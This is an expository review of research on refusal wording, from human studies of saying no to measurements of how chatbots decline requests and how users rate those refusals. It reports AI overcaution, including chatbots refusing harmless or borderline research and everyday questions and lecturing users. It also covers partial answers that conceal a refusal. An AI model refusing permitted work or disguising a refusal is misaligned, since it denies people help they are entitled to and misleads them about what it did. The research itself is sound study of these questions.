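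In the second experiment, the researchers asked 67 people in the street to give some time to a good cause. Half of the dump-and-chase group agreed, compared with 36 per cent of those who first heard a larger request, 26 per cent of those who first heard a smaller one and 13 per cent of those who heard an empty justification. Only the difference between the dump-and-chase and empty-justification groups was statistically significant. With so few people in each group, the technique's true effect could be much larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

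A reason for refusing can give the asker an opening to try again, but the evidence that this leads to success is weak. The experiments also don't show how often ordinary people would ask again, because the researchers making the requests had been told to persist. Most people who want someone to watch a bicycle would presumably ask the next passer-by instead.

Repeating a request without dealing with any obstacle seems to achieve little. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked 24 people to accompany youngsters at risk of drifting into crime on a two-hour museum trip. Sixteen refused, and only one of them agreed when then asked to spend two hours at the zoo with the same youngsters. A second request did much better when it was smaller than the first. Half of the people who were first asked to mentor young offenders, a much bigger commitment, later agreed to a zoo trip, compared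 with 17 per cent of those asked only about the zoo.

When the favour is wrong, making a larger request first may make people less likely to agree to a smaller one. Magdalena Paska (2002) had a researcher ask drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition for removing the parking spaces reserved for disabled people, and 37.5 per cent agreed. The researcher first asked other drivers to collect signatures for the petition, and they all refused. Only 12.5 per cent of them then signed it. Refusing the larger request may have made them think harder about the smaller one.

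Some people might succeed with a second request but never make one. Daniel Newark and colleagues suspect that people who need help often assume, mistakenly, that someone who has refused once will refuse again. They reason that refusing a request for help is uncomfortable, and that refusing a second time is likely to be uncomfortable too. If they are right, the number of second requests reflects what askers expect as much as how firm the refusals were.

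### "I don't" and "I can't"

The best-known advice on refusing is to say "I don't" instead of "I can't". It comes from a 2012 article about refusing oneself, *"I Don't" versus "I Can't"*, by the marketing researchers Vanessa Patrick and Henrik Hagtvedt. They argue that "I don't eat chocolate cake" describes a settled attitude, while "I can't eat chocolate cake" draws attention to an obstacle. Saying "I don't" should therefore make the speaker feel more in control and make the cake easier to resist.

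In their first experiment, 120 students learned to answer temptation with a phrase using either "don't" or "can't". On the way out they could choose a granola bar or a chocolate bar. Of those who took a snack, 64 per cent in the "don't" group chose granola, compared with 39 per cent in the "can't" group. The difference appeared only among students who cared a lot about healthy eating.

In a later study, 30 working women used a phrase to pursue their own health goals and reported on it for ten days, or until they decided it wasn't working. Eight of the ten women who said "I don't" lasted the full period, compared with one of the ten who said "I can't" and three of the ten who were told simply to say no. Patrick and Hagtvedt call this outcome persistence, but they mean that the women kept working toward their own goals, and nobody was asking them for anything.

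The advantage of "I don't" over "I can't" also reversed when people had an outside reason for their goal. Patrick and Hagtvedt asked 179 adults to imagine a year of regular workouts with a close friend. When skipping the gym would harm their own health, participants rated "I don't skip the gym" more effective than "I can't," by 5.98 to 4.79 on a nine-point scale. When it would harm the friend's health, they rated "I can't" higher, by 5.81 to 4.60. In another scenario, students found "I can't" more effective for losing weight before a friend's wedding. Patrick and Hagtvedt suggest that "can't" may express a commitment to someone else in these cases.

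Their companion paper, *How to Say "No"*, deals with refusing other people. Forty-four students in a professional selling class each had about three minutes to sell a newspaper subscription to a confederate posing as a customer. The confederates were trained to refuse with lines such as "I don't make spontaneous decisions about money" or the same sentence with "can't". The students then rated how convincing and effective the refusal was and how likely they were to respect it. The combined score averaged 7.05 out of 9 for "don't" and 5.80 for "can't".

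In a second study, 55 people imagined hosting a party at which a guest turned down chocolate cake. They rated "I don't eat chocolate cake" more persuasive than "I can't eat chocolate cake" (6.76 versus 5.89). They also thought "don't" revealed more about the guest's identity and showed more conviction, and statistical analysis suggested that this was why it was more persuasive. Patrick and Hagtvedt admit that conviction and persuasiveness are arguably close in meaning. People who consider a refusal determined will probably also call it effective, so the explanation may partly restate the result.

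Patrick and Hagtvedt also argue that excuses based on outside causes invite discussion and negotiation, while a refusal rooted in the speaker's identity does not. Sellers rated "I don't" as sounding firmer, which supports only part of this claim. The paper does not report how many more times each seller tried, although the exercise took place face to face and the attempts could have been counted. The cake study gave no chance to try again.

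### Do external excuses end a request?

The answer depends partly on whether a study measures people's desire to persist or their behaviour. People can report a desire to persist without any risk. Someone imagining themselves as a host, for example, can picture pressing cake on a guest without having to see the guest look unhappy. In the experiments by Cruz and by Mikolic and colleagues, participants dealt with a confederate who kept frustrating them, so researchers could observe their behaviour. However, those experiments were not designed to compare excuses. The sales exercise compared wordings in a live conversation, but it measured opinions rather than behaviour.

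The strongest argument for external excuses is that they should reduce the anger that turns a second request into a hostile one, because it is harder to blame someone for a cause outside their control. Such an excuse also need not imply that the asker's wish was unimportant, so it can be less threatening to face, and less threatening refusals produce less desire to persist. This also fits the finding that skilled requesters hold back when the other person says they are unable to comply. Most of the explanations that Fang and Zhao collected from Chinese students named something the student could not control, as if the students expected such excuses to work. But people may choose these reasons to protect a friendship, whether or not they stop the friend from asking again.

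The drawback of giving an external excuse is that the asker learns what the obstacle is and can offer to remove it, as the researchers did with dump-and-chase. The speaker then needs a new reason or has to give in. Even a reason nobody can remove may not be enough. Brenda, who did not want to run the half-marathon, had to find further reasons when Morrison pressed her. People also rated "I can't" as less convincing than "I don't", which also counts against external excuses.

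These results conflict less than they seem to, because "I can't eat chocolate cake" is a poor example of an external excuse. It doesn't say what prevents the guest from eating cake. A guest with an allergy and a guest on a diet that ends on Monday could both say "I can't". Few hosts would argue with an allergy, which is lasting and which they can do nothing about, but a host could respond to the diet by offering a slice to take home. An excuse is probably most likely to end a request if the asker believes it, sees no way around it and expects it to last. Patrick and Hagtvedt did not vary any of these conditions.

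"I don't" also differs from unwillingness. A customer who says "I don't make spontaneous decisions about money" is stating a personal rule that applies to every seller and slights none in particular. "I don't want your newspaper" would have expressed ordinary unwillingness, but the sellers never heard it. Because the customer chose the rule, a seller would also find it harder to treat as a shared obstacle than "My bank doesn't let me make spontaneous purchases."

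## How do current chatbots word their refusals?

When students in Fang and Zhao's study refused a favour, most of the reasons they gave were outside their control. Chatbots rarely give reasons of this kind, at least when the request is harmful. Li and colleagues found that chatbots explained what was wrong with the request in 70 per cent of their refusals of harmful requests, and cited a rule or an inability in 7 per cent.

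This also differs from the refusals of earlier models, which gave rise to the familiar picture of a chatbot that apologizes and cites its guidelines. When a user wanted an insult for a book, for example, the open model Vicuna-13B apologized, replied that "it goes against my programming to insult or demean anyone" and asked whether it could help with anything else. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) used another well-known stock phrase as the title of their experiment on refusals, *As an AI language model I cannot*.

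### How Li and colleagues coded the answers

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team. They tested four of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, and counted these as separate models, for a total of 16 models and 3,200 answers. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing whether models refuse, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts cover 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and invasion of privacy, with at least ten prompts for each.

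Coders first decide whether the answer provides all, part or none of what the user asked for. If it provides none, they record the reason given. They then record the answer's form, including the phrase used to decline and any apology, criticism or suggested alternative.

Each refusal is classified by one reason, the one closest to the declining phrase. A refusal that says "I can't do this because my guidelines forbid it" and later adds that somebody could get hurt is therefore policy-based, but it would be ethics-based if the two reasons changed places. As a result, the count of policy-based refusals misses some that mention a guideline later. The ethics-based category also includes short descriptions that are hardly lectures, such as "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone".

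Two of the researchers independently coded 100 answers to test the scheme. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what guessing would produce. If they agree on 90 per cent of answers and would agree on half by guessing, kappa is 0.8. The two researchers reached a perfect 1.0 on whether the model complied and on the reason for refusing, and averaged 0.953 on features of form. Both knew the coding scheme well, so people new to it might agree less.

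GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then coded all 3,200 answers. On the test set, it matched the human decision about compliance in 95 of 100 answers and the human choice of reason in 72 of 77 refusals, a kappa of 0.86 for both. It was less reliable at recognizing when a refusal supplied an alternative (kappa 0.61) or recommended a morally better course of action (0.59). A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, mostly agreed with GPT-5.5 about reasons but found only 6 of the 20 moral recommendations the researchers marked.

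Five of the 77 reasons were wrong. That error rate, about 6 per cent, is as large as the share of policy-based refusals. The true share of policy-based refusals could therefore be noticeably higher or lower, but errors on this scale could not close the gap with ethics-based refusals.

### The reasons models give

The models refused in 77 per cent of cases, complied fully in 17 per cent and complied partly in 4 per cent. Separate filters blocked most of the rest. Of the 2,461 refusals, 70 per cent were ethics-based, 23 per cent bare, 6 per cent policy-based and 1 per cent capacity-based.

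The models varied widely around these averages. For seven of them, the table shows the percentage of each model's refusals that used each reason and each of three features of form.

| Model | Ethics-based | Bare | Policy-based | Apologizes | Calls the request wrong | Supplies an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 92% | 0% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 68% | 12% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
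| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 5% | 21% | 4% | 91% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 10% | 14% | 25% | 78% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 18% | 6% | 61% | 72% | 45% |

Most of the bare refusals came from the three oldest models (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1). These models relied on templates, and GPT-4o used the same sentence for nearly three quarters of its bare refusals: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Without these three models, the ethics-based share rises to 84 per cent, the bare share falls to 9 per cent and the policy-based share stays at 6 per cent.

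Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro would see a rule cited in about one in five refusals, roughly six times as often as users of GPT-5.3 or Claude Opus 4.6. Whether rule-citing refusals lead people to look for workarounds therefore matters more for some products than for others. When most of these models don't give a moral reason, they usually give no reason. The figures leave out bots like the shop assistant that cannot offer free shipping, and a business's own rules may well produce far more policy-based refusals than requests for help with a crime do.

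Reasoning mode made no consistent difference. It cut the share of bare refusals from 18 to 9 per cent in Qwen3-32B but raised it from 9 to 15 per cent in GPT-5.3.

### Firm refusals with help attached

Nine in ten refusals directly rejected the requested action with a phrase such as "I can't help with that" or "I won't write that". Li and colleagues call the rest implicit, but many of those are still clear to a reader, such as "I don't feel comfortable" and "My guidelines won't allow me to do it". Fewer than one in ten refusals are therefore worded in a way that users could miss.

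The 16 models did little to soften their refusals. None used hedges like "I don't think I can", and only 3 per cent of refusals put an explanation before the "no". By contrast, an employee who can't stay late typically starts with "Uh, I'd really like to". In 13 of the 16 sets of answers, 55 to 91 per cent of refusals explicitly called the request or its purpose harmful, illegal, inappropriate or the like.

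The models offered another topic or task in 55 per cent of refusals and supplied a useful alternative in 39 per cent, sometimes doing both. One example of a supplied alternative in the coding guide is a list of public contact numbers in place of private ones. The 55 per cent figure overstates how often users learn of another option, because a closing line such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" counts as an offer. GPT-5.3 made offers in 85 per cent of its refusals but supplied an alternative in only 39 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom made offers (13 per cent) and usually just supplied an alternative (67 per cent).

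Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main model that still uses the phrase "As an AI". It referred to its role or its non-human status in 68 per cent of its refusals, while no other model did so in more than 10 per cent.

### Different harms, different refusals

The models refused 95 per cent of requests involving violent crime and 92 per cent of those involving sex-related crime, but only 47 per cent of requests for specialized advice. Their wording also varied by subject. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most empathetic and regretful and the least critical, but about 40 per cent of them still described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude toward people who self-harm, who may already feel ashamed.

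Refusals of sexual and violent requests were stated most explicitly and offered the fewest alternatives, but surprisingly many also seemed sympathetic. Concern for the user appeared in 23 per cent of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8 per cent of those about hate. Some of this concern implied that the user was ill. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues regard such replies as another form of condemnation and suspect that they could provoke users to contest the refusal.

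The set contains only 15 prompts about self-harm, 16 about sex-related crimes and ten about specialized advice, so a few unusual prompts could shift the comparisons for any of these categories. Each model's overall profile is steadier. When the researchers repeated the collection with 13 of the models and a partly new set of 262 prompts, the rates of the features differed from the original rates by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

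### The decline of the apology

Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4 per cent or less. OpenAI's rate fell from 94 per cent in GPT-4o to 40 per cent in GPT-5 and 4 per cent in GPT-5.3. Anthropic's fell from over 90 per cent in Claude Opus 3 to 40 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

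The decline in apologies is not universal. Qwen3-32B still apologized in 61 per cent of its refusals and Grok 4.20 in 25 per cent. The two Llama models never apologized, although they are among the oldest in the study. Their usual refusals were "I can't fulfill that request" and "I can't assist with that request". A model's developer therefore seems to matter at least as much as its release year.

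When OpenAI's newer models refuse a request, they usually say what is wrong with it and offer other help. GPT-4o nearly always refused without giving a reason, with wording such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request". GPT-5 gave an ethical reason in 73 per cent of refusals and GPT-5.3 in 87 per cent. The share of refusals that explicitly criticised the request rose from 4 per cent for GPT-4o to 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 61 per cent for GPT-5.3.

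Li and colleagues suggest that safety training on recent models may be making refusals more moralistic, but the results for Anthropic's models don't clearly support this. Claude Opus 3 was already strongly judgemental. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of refusals that criticised the request fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and the share that recommended a morally better course fell from 54 to 25 per cent. The researchers don't know whether developers removed the apologies on purpose or whether they disappeared as a side effect of training for something else.

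In its March 2026 announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI acknowledged complaints that the previous model could sound preachy and promised fewer unnecessary refusals and fewer "moralizing preambles". This is compatible with the high rate of criticism that Li and colleagues found in GPT-5.3, because the announcement concerns questions that the model should answer, while their prompts are ones it should mostly refuse.

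Chatbots may still apologize for other things, so a user could get an apology for a wrong date but none for a refusal. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology, and argue that chatbots are probably not the kind of agent that can really make one.

### How refusals pass moral judgement

In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) examined how criticism of users is worded in chatbot refusals, rather than how often it appears. The refusals were responses to requests that the systems treated as unsafe. She used appraisal analysis, a linguistic method that classifies the words people use to evaluate things. It separates, for example, expressions of feeling ("I'm sorry") from judgements of whether conduct is proper ("that would be inappropriate"). She also examined how these choices affect the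 relationship between the chatbot and the user.

Zappavigna found that the refusals opened apologetically but then made the matter seem more serious. Throughout the message, the chatbot judged what was proper and opposed the stance or behaviour it attributed to the user. The chatbots also reduced moral values to fixed phrases, advising users about what is "important" and what is "not appropriate". If a chatbot told the tenant "I'm sorry, but it's important to respect other people's privacy", it would move from deference to instruction, implying that the tenant needs to be taught about privacy when they may already respect it and only want a deposit back.

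This analysis helps explain why a refusal that opens with an apology may not be gentle. It also suggests that removing the apology changes a refusal less than the figures imply, because the refusal already contained a judgement. Apologetic openings are more typical of older models than of the newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

General moral lessons are now uncommon in some models. Li and colleagues recorded impersonal principles such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect" in 17 to 25 per cent of refusals by the Qwen models and 12 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in at most 4 per cent of those by any other model. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly criticize the particular request instead.

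Moral language can also appear in a refusal whose main reason is something else. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divided refusals into those where the model lacks the means to answer and those where it should not answer. They noticed many appeals to ethics in their data but did not create a separate category for them, because they mostly appeared with other reasons. If a count allows only one reason per refusal, its results depend heavily on how coders classify refusals that combine moral language with another reason.

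### Borderline requests

Li and colleagues chose prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. Chatbots may refuse an ambiguous request like the tenant's differently. They might cite a rule more often, because they have less reason to condemn a request when they cannot tell whether the user means harm.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 research prompts about protein design, divided equally into three groups. The models refused 20 per cent of the harmless prompts, 34 per cent of the borderline ones and 42 per cent of those involving dangerous organisms or toxins. Three AI judges sorted the reasons for refusal into 16 categories. The most common was "safety policy", meaning that the answer cites the model's policies or guidelines.

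This is weaker evidence of rule-citing than it looks. The 16 categories do not include refusals without a reason, so the judges had to put "I can't help with that" somewhere, and "safety policy" is a likely place. The categories also split moral reasons into misuse, biosecurity, ethics and law, which Li and colleagues would count together. Weidener and colleagues automatically assigned some filter blocks to "safety policy", although a block contains no words from the model. Their finding that 99.8 per cent of refusals by Anthropic's models belong in this category therefore cannot show that Claude models cite their guidelines. Weidener and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a few standard refusal templates.

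Another kind of borderline request is for help getting around somebody else's rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on such requests, using rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The rules came from bodies ranging from national governments to landlords. The models refused 75 per cent of the requests. In more than half of the refusals, they discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed but still declined to help, which gives the user reasoning to dispute.

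Some answers to borderline questions mix help and refusal. In the *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announcement, OpenAI shows how GPT-5.2 Instant responded to a request for the trajectory of a very long archery shot. It offered to explain the physics but refused to help hit a real target, because that could make a weapon more effective. It added that it had to keep to "safe, non-actionable help", which makes it sound as if it were following orders. GPT-5.3 Instant simply asked for the weight of the arrow and the distance. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, De Keulenaar (2025) looked for such intermediate responses in the answers of eight older models to 526 controversial questions from Reddit, and treated refusal as one of several ways to keep an answer moderate, along with defusing the question.

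Chatbots seldom refuse requests on most sensitive subjects. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and found refusal rates between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent. They repeated the test every two weeks and found unannounced changes. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 refused text related to Israel substantially more often than before. Any description of how a chatbot refuses may therefore go out of date without warning, and newer models have already succeeded GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6.

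### Blocks and later turns

Filter blocks were rare, at 58 of the 3,200 answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 accounted for 19 each. Li and colleagues' coding does not cover these blocks. In about 15 per cent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro delivered nothing, the user would have received no message from the model. The share can be much higher for some subjects. When Weidener and colleagues sent four Claude models 15 plainly dangerous biology prompts, five times each, a filter blocked every attempt.

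Li and colleagues also accessed the models through a programming interface. Consumer apps often add their own instructions, which can change the tone of a refusal. Each model received a single prompt and gave a single answer, so the figures describe only first refusals. A model that condemns a request at first might cite a guideline, repeat itself or comply when the user asks again.

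## Which refusal wordings do users prefer?

People rate refusals that give no reason lowest. The shift from GPT-4o's stock apology to refusals that say what is wrong with a request should therefore please users at least a little. But people much prefer an answer to any refusal, even if they want it for a malicious purpose. It is much less clear whether they prefer refusals that cite a rule or refusals that cite a harm, because the main studies grouped different kinds of reasons together.

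### Four ways of declining

The earliest of these experiments, *As an AI language model I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal, which Wester and colleagues called baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. A baseline refusal, such as "I can't help with that", was brief and gave no reason. One of the paper's two studies covered requests that a language model is technically unable to meet, and the other covered requests that policies restrict.

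Participants found the baseline style significantly more frustrating than the others, and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which is close to a redirection. This makes sense because a redirection gives users something to do next. For example, a tenant who learns that the managing agent can forward a letter has a way to reach the landlord, which a reason alone wouldn't provide.

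The experiment covered refusals based on limitations and on policies, but did not compare the two directly. Each study compared styles of declining the same sort of request. Comparing results across the two studies would not separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the request, since people ask for different things when they run into a missing tool than when they run into a policy. Users evidently want more than a bare "no", but they could prefer either reason.

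### Playing a harmless or a malicious user

Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their responses from this experiment: direct refusal (a bare refusal), explained refusal and redirection. They added partial and full compliance. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person used four mock chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and invasion of privacy.

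For each chatbot, participants chose two topics from a list of five, then saw one request with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive. For example, a user wanted to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to rescue a relative's family photos and messages or to expose someone's private conversations.

In one group, the chatbots answered every harmless request in full and refused every malicious one. In the other group, they did the reverse. Each participant saw all four types of refusal once, each with a different kind of risk. Each participant rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Half were of full answers, and each type of refusal received 480.

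The researchers used regression to estimate how much each refusal lowered a score compared with full compliance. For satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, the result was:

satisfaction = 5.52 − 3.45 × direct − 2.68 × explained − 2.74 × redirection − 1.41 × partial

Each word on the right equals 1 if the participant received that response and 0 if not. Full compliance therefore scored 5.52, and a direct refusal scored 5.52 − 3.45 = 2.07. The table gives scores calculated this way for five of the measures.

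| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, but satisfaction was still 2.68 points lower than with a full answer. Adding a reason also raised transparency by 1.53 points, about twice the gain in satisfaction.

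Even the gain of 0.77 may not come entirely from the reason. An explained refusal is longer than a direct one and mentions the subject of the request, so it may seem less mechanical whatever it says. The study could have tested this by giving a third group a refusal with an empty reason, much like the "because I can't watch it" that passers-by heard in the bicycle experiment. If the empty reason had worked as well as a real one, the content of the explanation would hardly have mattered.

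The wording of the direct refusals also complicates the comparison. The published example, "I'm not able to provide jokes right now", sounds like a temporary inability, so a user might reasonably try again in an hour.

### The advantage of partial compliance

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, about two fifths as much as a direct refusal did. It was also by far the least disturbing type of refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as the best strategy when the user's intent is unclear.

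Much of this advantage probably comes from what the answer contains. The participant who asked for classic jokes received no joke, but did receive a relevant sentence about wordplay, irony and unexpected punchlines. The direct and explained refusals gave no information on the subject, so they are the only pair in the experiment that differs mainly in wording.

Participants also rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal (4.41 against 4.25), although its purpose is to hide that the chatbot is refusing. The survey measured how transparent the response seemed, and an incomplete answer seems transparent to anyone who doesn't notice what is missing. Whether people like such answers doesn't settle whether it is honest for a chatbot to give them.

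Zheng and colleagues also see practical problems with partial answers. They have no precise rule for what to leave out, so a partial answer may still contain harmful information. It may also make a harmful purpose seem legitimate, because the chatbot never objects.

All of these scores are for refusals of requests that seemed harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Participants may have been reacting to the absurdity of refusing such questions. People who are refused help with a burglary are probably less surprised, so the results apply mainly to mistaken refusals of ordinary questions.

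### Expectations and motives

Participants also rated how well each response matched their expectations about what information the chatbot should share. Zheng and colleagues compared the influence of this rating with that of the assigned motive, using a measure called eta squared (η²), which is larger when a factor accounts for more of the variation in a score. For satisfaction, η² was 0.733 for the match with expectations and 0.000 for motive. For ethical appropriateness, it was 0.368 and 0.001. (For satisfaction, the values for the four factors in the analysis add up to more than one, so they cannot be slices of a single total.)

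The figure for expectations is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants answered both questions within a minute or so of reading the response. Someone who says that the chatbot shared what it should have, and then that they are satisfied, may be giving the same opinion twice. The correlation doesn't show that providers could make refusals more acceptable by announcing in advance what their chatbots will decline.

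The finding that motive had a tiny effect is uncertain for a different reason. The researchers assigned motives at random, which makes the comparison fair, but they could not confirm that participants stayed in character. Someone asked to imagine being a blackmailer may have rated the answer from their own point of view.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from a further analysis that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than those with harmless motives, but adding up the regression coefficients suggests the opposite. The regression includes the motive, the response and the participant's group, even though the motive and the response together determine the group. For example, anyone whose harmless request was refused must belong to the group in which chatbots refused harmless requests. There is therefore no unique way to divide the effect among the three variables,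 and the conclusion depends on which division the regression used.

The total for each combination of motive and response is still meaningful. Satisfaction with a direct refusal was about 0.7 points higher among participants with a malicious motive than among those with a harmless one. The difference was about 0.6 points for an explained refusal and almost zero for partial compliance. People seem to have minded a refusal somewhat less when they were pretending to have a malicious motive, as one would expect if they thought the refusal was deserved.

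### Votes in Chatbot Arena

People who bring their own questions to a chatbot have more at stake than people who play a role. In Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, users type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single prompt.

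Pasch sorted the answers by how the model responded and why. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons. In a technical refusal, it lacks the ability or information to answer. One annotator labelled 3,500 answers by hand, and a program trained on these labels classified the rest. The program correctly classified 88 per cent of the answers that Pasch had set aside for testing.

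| Answer | Number | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

When one model refused on ethical grounds and the other answered, the refusal won one vote in 25. Ethical refusals still did worse than technical ones when Pasch controlled for which models were competing, answer length and how closely each answer resembled the prompt. Compared with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4.

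### Is it the wording or the request?

These figures may mean that users dislike moral reasons and accept technical ones. Pasch interprets them this way, suggesting that a technical refusal describes a limit of the system, while an ethical refusal seems to judge the user and can feel patronizing. This is consistent with the linguistic analysis of face, in which a moral reason implies disapproval and inability does not.

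But the two kinds of refusal were responses to different requests. Pasch's example of a technical refusal responds to a question about the current price of gold, and the example of an ethical refusal responds to a question about hacking a computer. If one model has no live data, its rival may have none either, so any price the rival gives could be a guess and the refusal can win the comparison. But a user who wants to hack a computer sees one model decline and the other supply the instructions, and votes for the instructions. Pasch did not control for the subject of the request.

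The labels also depend partly on the request. "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" counts as an ethical refusal when the request is about hacking, although it contains no ethical reason. The ethical category therefore includes refusals that give no reason, which users like least in experiments. Pasch also counted an answer as an ethical refusal if it gave both an ethical and a technical reason.

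The best evidence that moral language isn't the main problem comes from answers that Pasch calls disclaimers, which mention a concern or limitation but still attempt the task. An example is a warning about gambling followed by the betting formula the user wanted. Ethical disclaimers won 27 per cent of their comparisons with ordinary answers. In the regression, they lowered the chance of winning by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 37.5 points for ethical refusals. Technical disclaimers lowered it by 9.8 points, so when users got an answer, an ethical remark reduced its chance of winning no more than a technical one did. This comparison is also imperfect, because disclaimers and refusals respond to different requests, but it suggests that most of the penalty for ethical refusals comes from withholding the answer.

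Users' preferences depend on the request. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects unsafe content, flagged 30 per cent of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. These refusals won 11 per cent of the time for flagged prompts and 7 per cent for unflagged ones. Many of the unflagged prompts were light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games, where an ethical refusal may well seem excessive.

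The win rate was 15 per cent for prompts about illegal activity, 5 per cent for sexual and violent prompts, and 17 per cent for hate, though the last figure is based on only about seven wins in 41 comparisons. Some of the difference between flagged and unflagged prompts may come from the opposing responses, since both models are more likely to refuse a plainly dangerous request. Ties were also more common for flagged prompts (45 per cent, against 38 per cent for unflagged ones).

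Wording also seems to matter somewhat. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the chance of winning by 9 percentage points, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt raised it by 1.6 points. Length made no significant difference for technical refusals, perhaps because users need no more explanation than "I don't have access to real-time data". Longer ethical refusals tend to include reasons and alternatives, but Pasch measured only the number of characters, so the reasons, the alternatives or the length itself could be responsible.

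Pasch's results are compatible with the finding that explanations help. Zheng and colleagues compared refusals that name a harm with refusals that give no reason, using the same set of requests. Pasch compared ethical refusals of some requests with technical refusals of others. An ethical refusal without its moral reason would probably look like "I can't help with that", which is not a technical refusal.

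### A rule, a harm or a limitation

In another experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), "explanation" meant telling users about a limitation, either that the chatbot had found too little information or that the information conflicted. These explanations made users more satisfied with refusals, as long as refusals were rare. The four studies therefore tested different things under similar names.

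| Study | Reason given in the refusal | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *As an AI language model I cannot* | Set in technical limitations in one study and policy restrictions in the other | Four styles, including a brief refusal with no reason |
| Zheng and colleagues | A possible harm, in the published examples | A direct refusal of the same kind of request |
| Pasch | An ethical, legal or safety concern, stated or implied | A technical refusal of other requests |
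| Nahar and colleagues | Missing or conflicting information | The same refusal with no reason |

In Zheng's experiment, the explained refusal of the request for jokes said that humour can be subjective and potentially offensive. The instructions for generating the refusals gave "such information could potentially enable harmful activities" as their example of a reason. Both reasons name a harm rather than a guideline, so the gain from explanation in this experiment may not extend to refusals such as "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses".

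Nor would it help to combine refusals that cite rules with refusals that name harms and report an average. If a share p of the explained refusals cites a rule, the average is:

average = p × score for a rule + (1 − p) × score for a harm

Average satisfaction with Zheng's explained refusals was 2.84. If half of them cited a rule and half named a harm, that average could come from a score of 2.07 for citing a rule, no better than giving no reason, and 3.61 for naming a harm. It could equally come from the reverse, and a developer should draw the opposite conclusion in that case.

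Users could plausibly prefer either refusals that cite a rule or refusals that cite a harm. Citing a rule avoids accusing the user but may seem bureaucratic, because the user doesn't learn why the rule exists or whether anybody considered their particular case. To find out which wording users prefer, researchers would need to show people two refusals of the same request, one citing a rule and the other a harm, that offer the same help and are about the same length.

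### What reward models prefer

Preferences also matter because developers use them to train chatbots. Developers commonly use a reward model, a program that scores answers, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, on the five types of response. They presented each request with no stated motive, with a harmless motive and with a malicious motive. Besides their own neutral requests, they used 440 that sound harmful but can be innocent in context.

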